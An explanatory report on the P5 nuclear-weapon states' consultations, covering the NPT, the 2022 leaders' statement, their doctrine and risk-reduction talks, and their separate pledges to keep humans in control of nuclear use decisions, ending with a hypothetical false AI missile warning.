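# The P5 process: the nuclear-weapon states' joint work on strategic risk reduction and AI

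## What the P5 process is and how it works

The P5 process is a series of consultations in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States discuss their duties under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, hence "P5", and the only states the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. Their officials have met under a rotating chair since 2009, mostly in private. In recent years they have mainly discussed how to lower the risk of war among themselves and doctrine, which is each state's declared policy on when and why it might use nuclear weapons. Other governments have begun to press for a promise that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

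### The treaty and the promises made under it

The NPT is a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them, the five nuclear-weapon states agree to work towards giving theirs up, and all parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Diplomats call these the treaty's three pillars of non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful uses. Only a state that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan do not qualify. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, as the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA recounts in *NPT Review Conference 2026*. The non-nuclear states gave up the leverage they would have had if the treaty could expire.

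The disarmament side of the bargain is in Article VI, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no date for disarmament and names no forum. The five have been careful to describe these obligations as shared, noting after their first conference, in 2009, that they apply to all NPT parties. The text is in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty documents from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

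The parties normally hold a review conference every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. Russia did so alone in 2022. In 2026 several states were ready to block agreement, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), and the conference became the third in a row to end without one. The parties last adopted a final document, which included an action plan on disarmament, in 2010.

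These texts differ in legal weight. A treaty obligation such as Article VI binds a state under international law unless the state formally withdraws from the treaty. A final document records political commitments but does not amend the treaty, and a government that ignores it faces criticism but has not broken the law. Such commitments can still change what governments do. The 2010 document called for regular national reports, and France (2025) submitted one under those provisions. The commitments can also lose influence over time. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020), a study of the P5 process, reports a critic's claim that the five states were questioning whether the commitments of 2000 and 2010 still applied.

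A government can normally withdraw a unilateral declaration. The British minister Doughty, in *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, called his country's moratorium on nuclear test explosions "voluntary". France's ambassador, Lazar-Sury (2026), in *Pillar I*, listed a 50% cut in the French arsenal among her country's unilateral measures since the 1990s. Yet in March 2026 the French president announced that France would strengthen its arsenal again. In France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026), the foreign minister defended the decision as suited to a worse strategic environment. It therefore matters whether someone asking for "binding language" on AI and nuclear weapons means a treaty clause or, more loosely, a sentence in a final document.

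Such language would apply to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that connect the first sign of an attack to an order to fire. Satellites and radars provide warning. In the next stage, called decision support, staff and computers turn the data into an assessment and a set of options. A leader then decides, and secure links carry the order to the crews of submarines, missiles and bombers. AI could be used at any of these stages. It could flag a launch in sensor data, merge intelligence reports, rank the options, keep damaged networks running or, in the extreme case, issue the launch order itself. A promise of human control over the decision rules out that last use. It may not cover the earlier ones, even though a false warning or a skewed list of options can influence a decision that a person still formally makes.

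### Origins, chairs and meetings

The forum began as a plan for a technical conference on verification, or how to prove that a state has dismantled its warheads. On 5 February 2008 the British defence secretary, Des Browne, told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiate disarmament treaties, that Britain would host the conference for the five states' nuclear laboratories. By the time the five met in London on 3–4 September 2009, the agenda had widened and, as Hoell and Persbo recount, policy officials had largely replaced the scientists. The 2005 review conference had failed, and the five wanted to show the non-nuclear states before the next one, in 2010, that they took Article VI seriously.

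After 2010 the five states volunteered in turn to coordinate the process. The coordinator, or chair, organises the work and hosts the formal conference if there is one. France hosted in 2011, the United States in 2012, Russia in 2013, China in 2014, the United Kingdom in 2015 and the United States again in 2016. Relations then became so poor that neither France in 2017 nor Russia in 2018 convened a conference, though senior officials still met on the margins of other events.

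China revived the forum when it took the chair in July 2018 and hosted a conference in Beijing in January 2019. The United Kingdom chaired in 2019–2020. The next conference was held in Paris in December 2021, and Bloomberg News' *Five Nuclear Powers Held Talks in Dubai in February* (2023) still described it as the last full one. The United States held the chair by February 2023. Russia held it from August 2023, according to the Primakov Center, a Moscow institute that ran side meetings for the Russian chair. China took over after July 2024, the United Kingdom in September 2025, and France in 2026. France had said in April and May that it would assume the chair "this summer". None of the five appears to have announced the exact date, but France held the chair by the autumn, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

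Heads of state or government have never attended. Some delegations have been at the level of undersecretary or deputy minister, others at the level of technical experts. In 2020, when the process was most extensive, Hoell and Persbo found several layers of meetings. The "principals" meetings ranked above the working groups and the ambassadors' sessions in Geneva. Senior officials used them to review progress on the margins of NPT preparatory sessions and of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

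The P5 process has no written rules. Officials from the five told Hoell and Persbo that it is "inherently informal" and warned against attempts to define procedures for it. In practice the five work by consensus, because every capital must agree to the wording of a joint text. The published record is therefore thin. The five have issued joint statements and some working products, but they do not publish what each of them said. Since 2015 they have also tended to brief a group of twelve non-nuclear states, including Australia, Germany and Japan. At the London conference in February 2020, outsiders pressed them for examples of misunderstandings that their doctrine talks had cleared up, and they declined to give any.

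### What the five have produced

China has led the longest-running project, a glossary of nuclear terms. The five states set up a working group in 2011 and presented a first edition at the 2015 review conference. The idea came from American and Soviet negotiators, who had learned that the two sides could read the same word differently. Several non-nuclear states were unimpressed because many definitions came straight from existing glossaries and vocabulary on disarmament was missing. Officials from the five answered that adopting old definitions together reaffirmed earlier work. By February 2020 they had finished a second edition, which still needed their governments' approval.

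The five considered a standard form for national reports in 2012 and agreed in 2013 to continue the work under French leadership. King's College London's *The P5 Process* (2020) counts the resulting common form, which covers postures, stockpiles and doctrines, among the forum's few concrete results. The form has not made disclosure uniform. Hoell and Persbo found that the five states' published doctrines still varied in detail, and they proposed that all five answer the same three written questions, including when each would consider using nuclear weapons.

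Work on verification, the original purpose of the process, began promisingly. In April 2012 Britain hosted an expert meeting on lessons from its research with Norway on disarmament verification. That June in Washington, the five heard about inspections under New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and visited the centre the United States uses to exchange notifications under arms control agreements. The five agreed their first formal workplan in Beijing in 2019. It covered the glossary, doctrines, a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), peaceful uses, and a protocol to the treaty that makes Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but it did not include verification. An ambassador from one of the five told Hoell and Persbo that the focus had moved from verification to trust and transparency.

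The way the five report on their meetings has changed even more. After three days in Washington in June 2012, they issued a joint statement of fourteen paragraphs, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. The statement covers all three pillars of the NPT. It records work such as the briefings on verification and a work plan for the glossary, with China in charge. It also says that all five agreed that states should uphold their moratoria on nuclear tests and that talks on a fissile material ban should begin at once. The five promised a fourth conference as well. Outsiders could later hold them to much of this, and the glossary did appear.

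China, as chair, alone issued the five-sentence notice of the Dubai meeting on 4 December 2024. It gives the date and place, lists the participants, and reports a "candid discussion" of nuclear doctrines. By China's account, the parties agreed that the discussion was timely, and China would continue to facilitate the talks. The notice contains no shared position on testing or fissile material, no task for anyone but the chair, and no date for another meeting. Russia's notices of two meetings earlier that year give the date, place and participating states but not the subject. The communiqués of 2012 and 2013 give a fair idea of what was discussed, but outsiders cannot tell from the 2024 notices whether a given topic, including AI, came up.

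### The war in Ukraine

Much of this contraction followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, seven weeks after the leaders of the five had jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* describes a public split at that August's review conference, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States opened with their own statement condemning Russia, while China condemned the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* says the P5 process stopped altogether after the invasion. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the dialogue as on hold by the end of 2022 and reportedly limited to experts. SIPRI's account fits better with the fact that experts from all five states met in Dubai in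 February 2023.

That meeting set the pattern. It took place at expert level, but the Arms Control Association (2023) noted that each side brought people from its foreign and defence ministries and its armed forces, and took this as a sign of serious intent. In June 2023 foreign and defence ministry experts met again in Cairo, with American nuclear security officials in the US delegation, according to Fox Business' *US organizes nuclear weapons meeting with China, Russia, France, UK*. The meetings since the invasion for which there is a public trace are these:

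| Date and place | Chair | Level | Subject, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 February 2023, Dubai | United States | Expert | Reducing the risk of nuclear war |
| 13–14 June 2023, Cairo | United States | Expert | Strategic risk reduction, doctrines and policy |
| 29 February 2024, Riyadh | Russia | Working level | Not published |
| 23 July 2024, Geneva | Russia | Working level | Not published |
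| 4 December 2024, Dubai | China | Expert | Doctrines |
| Two meetings, September–December 2025 | United Kingdom | Not published | Doctrines, perceptions of risk, practical steps to reduce it |
| Week of 5 October 2026, New York | France | Not published | Doctrines and postures, according to unnamed diplomats |

The officials who now attend are two bureaucratic levels below those who attended before the war, and they discuss only nuclear posture and risk reduction, according to *The Potential of the P5 Process*, from the Arms Control Association. Some participants consider the discussion at this level more substantive. The same article describes these sessions as the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, which partly explains why all five states keep attending. A month after the New York meeting, none of the governments had described it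 publicly. It is known because several diplomats spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association.

Some of the process's problems predate the war. The conferences had lapsed once before, in 2017 and 2018, and in 2020 King's College London reported a worry that some of the five might use the forum as an excuse to avoid bilateral talks. In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, a commentator on American policy now accuses China of doing this, and faults both the Chinese and the British chairs for lack of ambition. Doughty, by contrast, saw the British year as an effort to promote practical measures that reduce risk.

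### Why the forum cannot negotiate a treaty

The P5 process has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Hoell and Persbo stress that taking part creates no legal commitment to negotiate new arms control. They suggest that some of the five states fear being drawn gradually into formal talks and would lose interest if anyone presented the meetings as a first step. Hoell and Persbo prefer to leave open whether informal talks of this sort satisfy Article VI. Browne, whose proposal started the process, has been harsher, calling the result a "cartel".

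The obstacle is political, since no law prevents the same five governments from opening negotiations at any time. One expert quoted by Hoell and Persbo urged them to negotiate on fissile material, pointing out that only three nuclear-weapon states had negotiated the NPT. The five have instead sent that subject to the Conference on Disarmament. In 2011, 2012 and 2013 they called for an immediate start to negotiations there, and they held two technical meetings of their own in 2019 and 2020. In April 2026 Doughty was still expressing support for negotiations "to commence".

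The United States has since proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability. Britain and France support the idea, but France does so on the condition that the talks take account of how much smaller the French and British arsenals are than those of the other three.

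## The 2022 statement and the five's talks on doctrine and risk

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states released a joint statement on nuclear war and arms races, the highest-level text they have agreed. The statement is five short paragraphs long and is known mainly for stating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". SIPRI noted that month that the five had never before affirmed this principle together.

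### How the five came to agree

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the sentence famous at their 1985 Geneva summit, in a longer statement announcing continued talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Treaties that cut both arsenals followed, and the European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* credits the sentence with helping to bring them about. That may overstate its role. The International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (2024) traces the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to a series of concessions by Gorbachev. According to Gittings's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, the sentence also alarmed allies and defence establishments. NATO's defence rested partly on a threat to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional attack was succeeding.

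Similar worries delayed agreement among the five. China had called for a joint affirmation for several years, and Russia said it had proposed one to President Trump in 2018. Presidents Biden and Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so soon afterwards. By 1 December, only France and the United Kingdom were still blocking agreement, according to *Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation* (Meier, 2021). Some diplomats told the European Leadership Network that the sentence was self-evident, and others that it would constrain nuclear policy unnecessarily. British and French officials and experts argued privately that it would undercut the credibility of their deterrents, or mean nothing because nobody could trust China and Russia to honour it.

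The European Leadership Network lobbied both governments and wrote privately to President Macron that December. Its director later said the campaign had made "a real impact", though this is the network's assessment of its own work. The timing probably mattered too, since a review conference was due to open on 4 January and the five had little else to bring to it. They released the statement even though the pandemic had postponed the conference again. In March 2026 Thomas Countryman, a former American official, wrote for the network that his experience in 2021 made him doubt the five could agree even to repeat the sentence, because each would probably insist on explanatory text that diluted it.

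### What each clause commits them to

The statement is a political declaration that repeats the five's existing duty under Article VI and creates no new legal obligation. The leaders begin by calling avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". That sentence does not cover wars between one of the five and a state without nuclear weapons.

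The famous sentence in the 2022 statement rejects the idea that anyone could win a nuclear war, but it does not forbid using a nuclear weapon. A government planning a small nuclear strike to halt a conventional war can argue that the strike would prevent a nuclear war. Nikolai Sokov explains in the IISS study that Russian doctrine has since 2000 allowed limited nuclear use against an enemy with superior conventional forces in a regional conflict. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes the American official Elbridge Colby on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation.

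The leaders also affirm that nuclear weapons, while they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". "Aggression" is much broader than "nuclear attack", so a state can threaten to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion and still claim to comply. Four of the five keep that option, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

The leaders reaffirm that none of their weapons are aimed at one another or at any other state. The pledge builds on earlier bilateral pledges between China and Russia in 1994 and China and the United States in 1998. It covers where missiles are aimed in peacetime but does not require any state to give up its war plans or target lists. Other governments cannot verify it, and a crew can load new coordinates quickly.

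Each state also "intends" to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. Such measures include codes that lock a weapon and rules that require two people to act together. The leaders set no common standard for these measures and do not offer to show one another what they have done.

In the 2022 statement, the five say they intend to seek diplomatic ways to prevent an arms race, and they restate the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. They do not promise to cap their arsenals or stop building new weapons.

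The statement does not mention AI, NC3 or human control. Its clause on unauthorised or unintended use comes closest, because a launch that a machine started without an order would be both. The clause would not cover a strike that a leader ordered because of a false software warning, since that strike would be authorised and intended.

### What followed

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion did not contradict the leaders' words about war between nuclear-weapon states. Russia's nuclear threats were harder to reconcile with the clause about defensive purposes, because Russia used them to discourage other countries from helping a state it had attacked. The Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* reports that in 2025 a group of 48 states condemned this "irresponsible and threatening nuclear rhetoric". Russia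 calls its deterrence defensive, and the five had not agreed on a test for what counts as defensive.

In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new version lowers the threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. The revision fits the wording of the 2022 statement, which has no clause on first use, but it makes nuclear use conceivable in more situations.

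In March 2026, President Macron announced a larger French arsenal and adopted a new policy of "forward deterrence", under which France could temporarily station nuclear strike aircraft in allied countries. By June, ten NATO members had begun or planned consultations with France, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). The policy responds to European doubts about American protection, and France can present it as deterring aggression.

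China's build-up is relevant to the promise to prevent an arms race. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, summarised in the same Arms Control Association article, estimates that China deployed 24 to 34 more missiles during 2025. China has also put some missiles in silos at higher readiness and is developing the ability to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. SIPRI thinks China may be moving away from the strictest reading of no first use. China says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires and does not intend to enter an arms race with anyone.

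None of these governments clearly broke the statement, which is a good reason to call it empty. It restrains little if a nuclear build-up, a lower threshold for use and nuclear threats during an invasion can all be said to comply with it. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Putin and Trump repeated its central sentence at a summit in Shenzhen, in the four-point text that appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed it as a recycled "ancient vow". Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the Shenzhen text useful but "woefully insufficient", and noted that the 2022 statement had gone further on disarmament.

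The case for the statement is that governments still use it to make demands of one another. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls a no-first-use policy a "logical first step" towards implementing the statement. In the United Nations working paper *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), France, the United Kingdom, the United States and 14 other states recommend that governments reaffirm it. Italy, which hosts American nuclear weapons, also cites it. When a government makes a nuclear threat, critics can point to a text that all five leaders accepted. But each government interprets the text to fit its own policy, and the five have no procedure for settling disagreements over its meaning.

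### Strategic risk reduction and the objection to it

Four weeks before the leaders' statement, the five set out their approach in more detail in a joint working paper, *Strategic risk reduction* (2021), dated 7 December 2021 and numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.33. The paper defines risk reduction as lowering the chance of nuclear use and of any armed conflict in which a nuclear-armed state takes part. As Hoell points out in *Working paper on strategic risk reduction* (2022), NPT parties disagree over whether to work on "nuclear" or "strategic" risks. The strategic approach includes conventional conflicts that could escalate, so it addresses relations among the powers as well as the weapons.

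The five name three elements. Dialogue should build confidence, clearer communication should reduce misunderstanding, and crisis tools should give leaders more time to decide and a way to check what the other side intends. The paper then lists measures:

- hotlines, military channels and advance notice of missile launches
- regular bilateral talks on strategic stability
- the P5 process itself, the glossary and the discussion of doctrines
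- political statements of restraint
- de-targeting
- bilateral channels for crisis communication

Most of these already existed. Taking weapons off high alert, which non-nuclear states often request, does not appear. Hoell welcomed the plan for a working group and the leaders' declaration that followed, both of which he had recommended, but he still wanted the five to agree a programme of work.

The working group was to cover doctrines and risk reduction as "separate but related topics", with military and diplomatic experts present. They are related because a government that misreads when another would use nuclear weapons may cross the other's threshold without knowing it, or mistake a routine deployment for preparation to attack. Explaining doctrine should make both errors less likely. But the five concede in the same paper that some deterrence strategies depend on ambiguity. A government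 that wants an adversary to be unsure of its threshold will not explain it to the adversary's officials.

Many non-nuclear states have a more basic complaint, that risk reduction will distract from disarmament or replace it. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a survey for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists Egypt, Iran and South Africa among them. Hotlines and doctrine talks make arsenals safer to keep, and a government can point to them as progress while it builds more warheads. The five's paper gives this suspicion some support, since it describes the safety and security of nuclear weapons as essential to "a credible and effective deterrent".

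The five answer that risk reduction complements the treaty's goals and is consistent with their long-term efforts towards disarmament. France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in the 2025 working paper, which China and Russia did not sign, agreeing that risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament. The answer is sound in principle, because a state can keep a hotline and still dismantle warheads, but the five's conduct is less reassuring. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five worked together at the conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, while the final version still called for dialogue to "reduce strategic risks". Attention in Germany has similarly shifted from multilateral disarmament towards risk reduction, according to Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues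 (2026) in *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*.

### How the doctrine exchanges work, and where they stall

Sahil Shah's April 2026 assessment for the European Leadership Network is the best public account of the talks. Each state formally presents its nuclear doctrine. This builds basic familiarity, but Shah calls the exchanges "largely static" because they do not test how the other states interpret the presentations. They also leave out the gap between declared doctrine and actual forces. For example, an American official can listen to China explain its no-first-use policy and still wonder why China needs missiles that it can launch on warning.

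The five's work on risk reduction has mostly been limited to identifying what drives risk and how each state perceives it. Shah doubts they can agree even on that, given how differently they assess threats. Russia, and to a lesser extent China, have resisted adding new measures, though both had recently become willing to discuss specific types of tools. The Western states have also held back, refusing "business as usual" with Russia since the invasion, and Britain as chair was cautious about widening the agenda or sending more senior officials. Do Hung Viet, president of the 2026 review conference, was somewhat more hopeful and saw growing interest in risk reduction among the five despite their divisions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

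Shah proposes modest remedies. Each state could describe how it understands another's doctrine and let that state correct it. The five could also walk through a hypothetical crisis and explain in general terms how their doctrines would apply at each stage. They could supply official translations of doctrinal documents and map the crisis hotlines between each pair of capitals. Washington and Moscow have centres staffed around the clock, but not every pair has an equivalent, and no line connects all five. None of these steps would require a government to change its policy, though officials would be asked to reveal more about their thresholds in the exercises than they do in prepared speeches.

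### China's no-first-use proposal

China wants the five to agree on a change of policy. The Chinese foreign ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), which it submitted as an NPT working paper that July, proposes a treaty or, failing that, a political statement in which each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a state could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. China had sent the other four a draft treaty in 1994, and it offered to discuss the new version in the P5 process, which it was about to chair.

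Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association argues in the IISS study that if all five kept a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, nuclear war among them could never begin. He regards a joint statement as an achievable first step, and notes that China and Russia have had a bilateral no-first-use pledge since 1994. Amy Woolf, an American specialist, replies there that the proposal leaves every state able to strike first and provides no way to verify the promise. She adds that removing the nuclear threat could make conventional war more likely. American officials also ask how a no-first-use policy fits with China's expanding arsenal.

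Russia has been more polite. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, found "grains of reason" in the proposal but said further steps depended on the West. Sokov thinks Russia, which dropped its own no-first-use policy in 1993 to compensate for weak conventional forces, is avoiding an open refusal to a partner it needs. Britain and France have consistently rejected the idea. China was still pressing it in May 2026, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026).

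### The American proposals of 2026

After New START expired in February 2026, the United States called for strategic stability talks among all five nuclear-weapon states. In March, Countryman could find no detailed plan for them. According to the *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (Yeaw, 2026), American officials presented proposals on transparency, risk reduction and confidence-building to the other four in April. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible, did not publish the proposals.

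One proposal became public on 8 May, when an American delegate said that Washington had suggested a P5 working group to clarify the scope of the five states' moratoria on nuclear testing. The United States accuses China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denies. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) objected that all five had already settled the scope during the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, when they accepted that the treaty bans explosions of any size. New talks on definitions could weaken that understanding. The same article supported technical talks on monitoring former test sites, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States also proposed that month.

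On 29 April Yeaw told the review conference that Russia and China had shown "some willingness to engage". The same day China's disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said his country had "no interest" in the talks and called them an attempt to shift responsibility away from the state with the largest arsenal. Ryabkov said after the conference that the conditions for a strategic dialogue were "fundamentally lacking". Russia and China both wanted Washington to accept Russia's offer to observe the New START limits for another year.

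By the autumn the United States had shifted its efforts towards a smaller group. In September Trump called for three-way negotiations with China and Russia, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). At Shenzhen the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. If China has dropped that condition, one of the main obstacles to negotiations has gone, but the talks would take place without Britain and France.

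## Whether AI in nuclear command has been on the five's agenda

No public account of a P5 meeting since 2022 names AI as a subject. All five governments have declared that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of the decision to use them, but each did so alone, in a pair or in a group of three. The five have made no such declaration together, and there is no public sign that they have discussed how to put one into practice.

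### What the accounts of the meetings contain

The public record of the 2023 and 2024 meetings mentions doctrine and risk reduction at most, and Russia's notices name no subject, so the absence of AI from them doesn't show that officials didn't discuss it. China's original notice of its December 2024 meeting in Dubai mentioned doctrines. Its April 2026 national report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), added "strategic risks and other issues". A chair's notice can evidently leave out subjects that officials discussed.

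Britain's silence on AI is a little more informative. The British government had promised human control in 2022 and had urged other nuclear states to do the same, so it had good reason to report any serious discussion of AI while it held the chair. It also had a chance to add material after its first draft. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) said that it left some topics for the final version. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints the final report's passage on the British chair, published in February 2026, and it does not mention AI.

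In June 2026 the British disarmament ambassador, David Riley, discussed the review conference with parliamentarians. British Pugwash's summary of the discussion, *After the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), credits Britain with promoting risk reduction through the P5 process. Its examples include crisis communications and doctrinal exchanges, but not AI. France's plans for its term as chair do not mention AI either. In April the French foreign minister said the five would be urged to discuss risk reduction, a moratorium on producing fissile material, the test-ban treaty and strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association. AI could come up under risk reduction or strategic stability.

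China's national report mentions AI in a paragraph on strategic stability, which refers to an understanding between Xi and Biden, but not in its two paragraphs on the P5 process. This suggests that China has treated the subject mainly as a matter between itself and the United States.

Two outside assessments are better evidence than these omissions. In April 2026, while Britain held the chair, Sahil Shah wrote for the European Leadership Network of "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle of human control. Neither assessment rules out a passing mention. American nuclear doctrine has included a pledge on human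 control since October 2022, so an American official presenting that doctrine to the other four may well have mentioned it. If AI has come up at all, it was most likely as a detail of one state's doctrine.

### Attempts to bring the subject in

In a working paper for the August 2022 review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. China and Russia did not join them.

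For the next two years, American diplomacy on military AI took place mostly outside the P5 process. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in an April 2024 interview that the P5 experts were discussing doctrine, misunderstandings and risk reduction (Arms Control Association, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, 2024). When the interviewers turned to AI, Stewart talked about a separate American-led declaration on its military use, which 54 countries had endorsed by then. China did not join that declaration (SIPRI, 2026).

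On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, Stewart's principal deputy, made the clearest public link between the two subjects. He told an online briefing that a statement from China and Russia matching the Western pledges would be "very welcome in a P5 context", The Edge Malaysia reported. Dean was appealing to two governments through the press, and by "P5" he may have meant the five states rather than the forum, so the remark does not show that American officials had raised AI at a P5 meeting.

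That September, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the wording of the 2022 working paper. France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it. China did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The White House had already disclosed that China was refusing to make this commitment.

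Two months later, in November 2024, Xi Jinping met Biden and affirmed with him "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The narrower scope of this sentence may help explain why China accepted it but not the Seoul text. It covers only the decision, while the Seoul text covers every critical action that informs a decision, which would include early warning and staff work. China may also have preferred a text it had negotiated as an equal to one that Western governments had already drafted.

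The Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet lists no equivalent statement by Trump and Xi, and China's April 2026 national report still relied on the Biden text. Both documents predate the November summit in Shenzhen, so they cannot show whether the two presidents discussed the subject there.

### What each of the five has promised

Russia was the last of the five to make a statement specifically about human control of nuclear weapons. In December 2024, in comments to the United Nations on military AI, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint". Its national report for the 2026 review conference went further, calling human involvement in nuclear matters decisive and strict control by the country's leaders "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), from the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, welcomed the passage, and its author knew of no earlier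 Russian statement like it.

The principal commitments, most of them as the Arms Control Association quotes them, are these:

| State | Commitment | Instrument and date | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To retain "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use | National report to the NPT review conference, May 2026; similar wording in the Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, as the current administration's policy |
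| United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever the use of AI | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, June 2022; also the joint working paper of 2022 | Yes; no known withdrawal |
| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper with the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Yes; France cited it in its national report for the 2026 conference |
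| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation by Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Yes; China repeated it in April 2026 |
| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | National report for the 2026 review conference | Yes; it is Russia's most recent statement |

These political declarations differ in what they cover. The three Western states promise human involvement in informing, making and carrying out nuclear decisions. China's affirmation with the United States covers only the decision itself. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 refers more broadly to keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control, but it does not specify which steps in a nuclear decision people must carry out. Russia describes its existing practice as giving humans a "decisive"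 role, which allows machines a smaller role.

US law covers less than the executive branch has committed to. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That clause concerns carrying out an order, but the commitment to keep a human involved in informing the President comes from the executive branch, so a later administration could drop it without going to Congress. The Trump administration has kept it, though its May 2026 wording omits the 2022 reference to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the decision.

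### What a promise about the decision leaves open

Even if all five states signed the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on, it would not specify how any of them should use AI in the minutes before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

In a hypothetical crisis, with invented figures, a warning system that uses AI falsely reports missiles heading for the capital. They appear to be 25 minutes away when the first data arrive. The software takes four minutes to merge satellite and radar data, and officers need five more to check the result and reach the leader. An order to fire must go out eight minutes before impact if the country's land-based missiles are to survive, which leaves the leader eight minutes to decide.

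The screen shows an attack at "99%" because the software detects 99 of every 100 real attacks. It also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the chance of an attack on any day of such a crisis is one in ten thousand. Over 100,000 such days, there would be ten real attacks and about a hundred false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real, but a leader with eight minutes could easily read the screen as near certainty. If the software has also ranked the options on the assumption that the attack is real, waiting may be at the bottom of the list.

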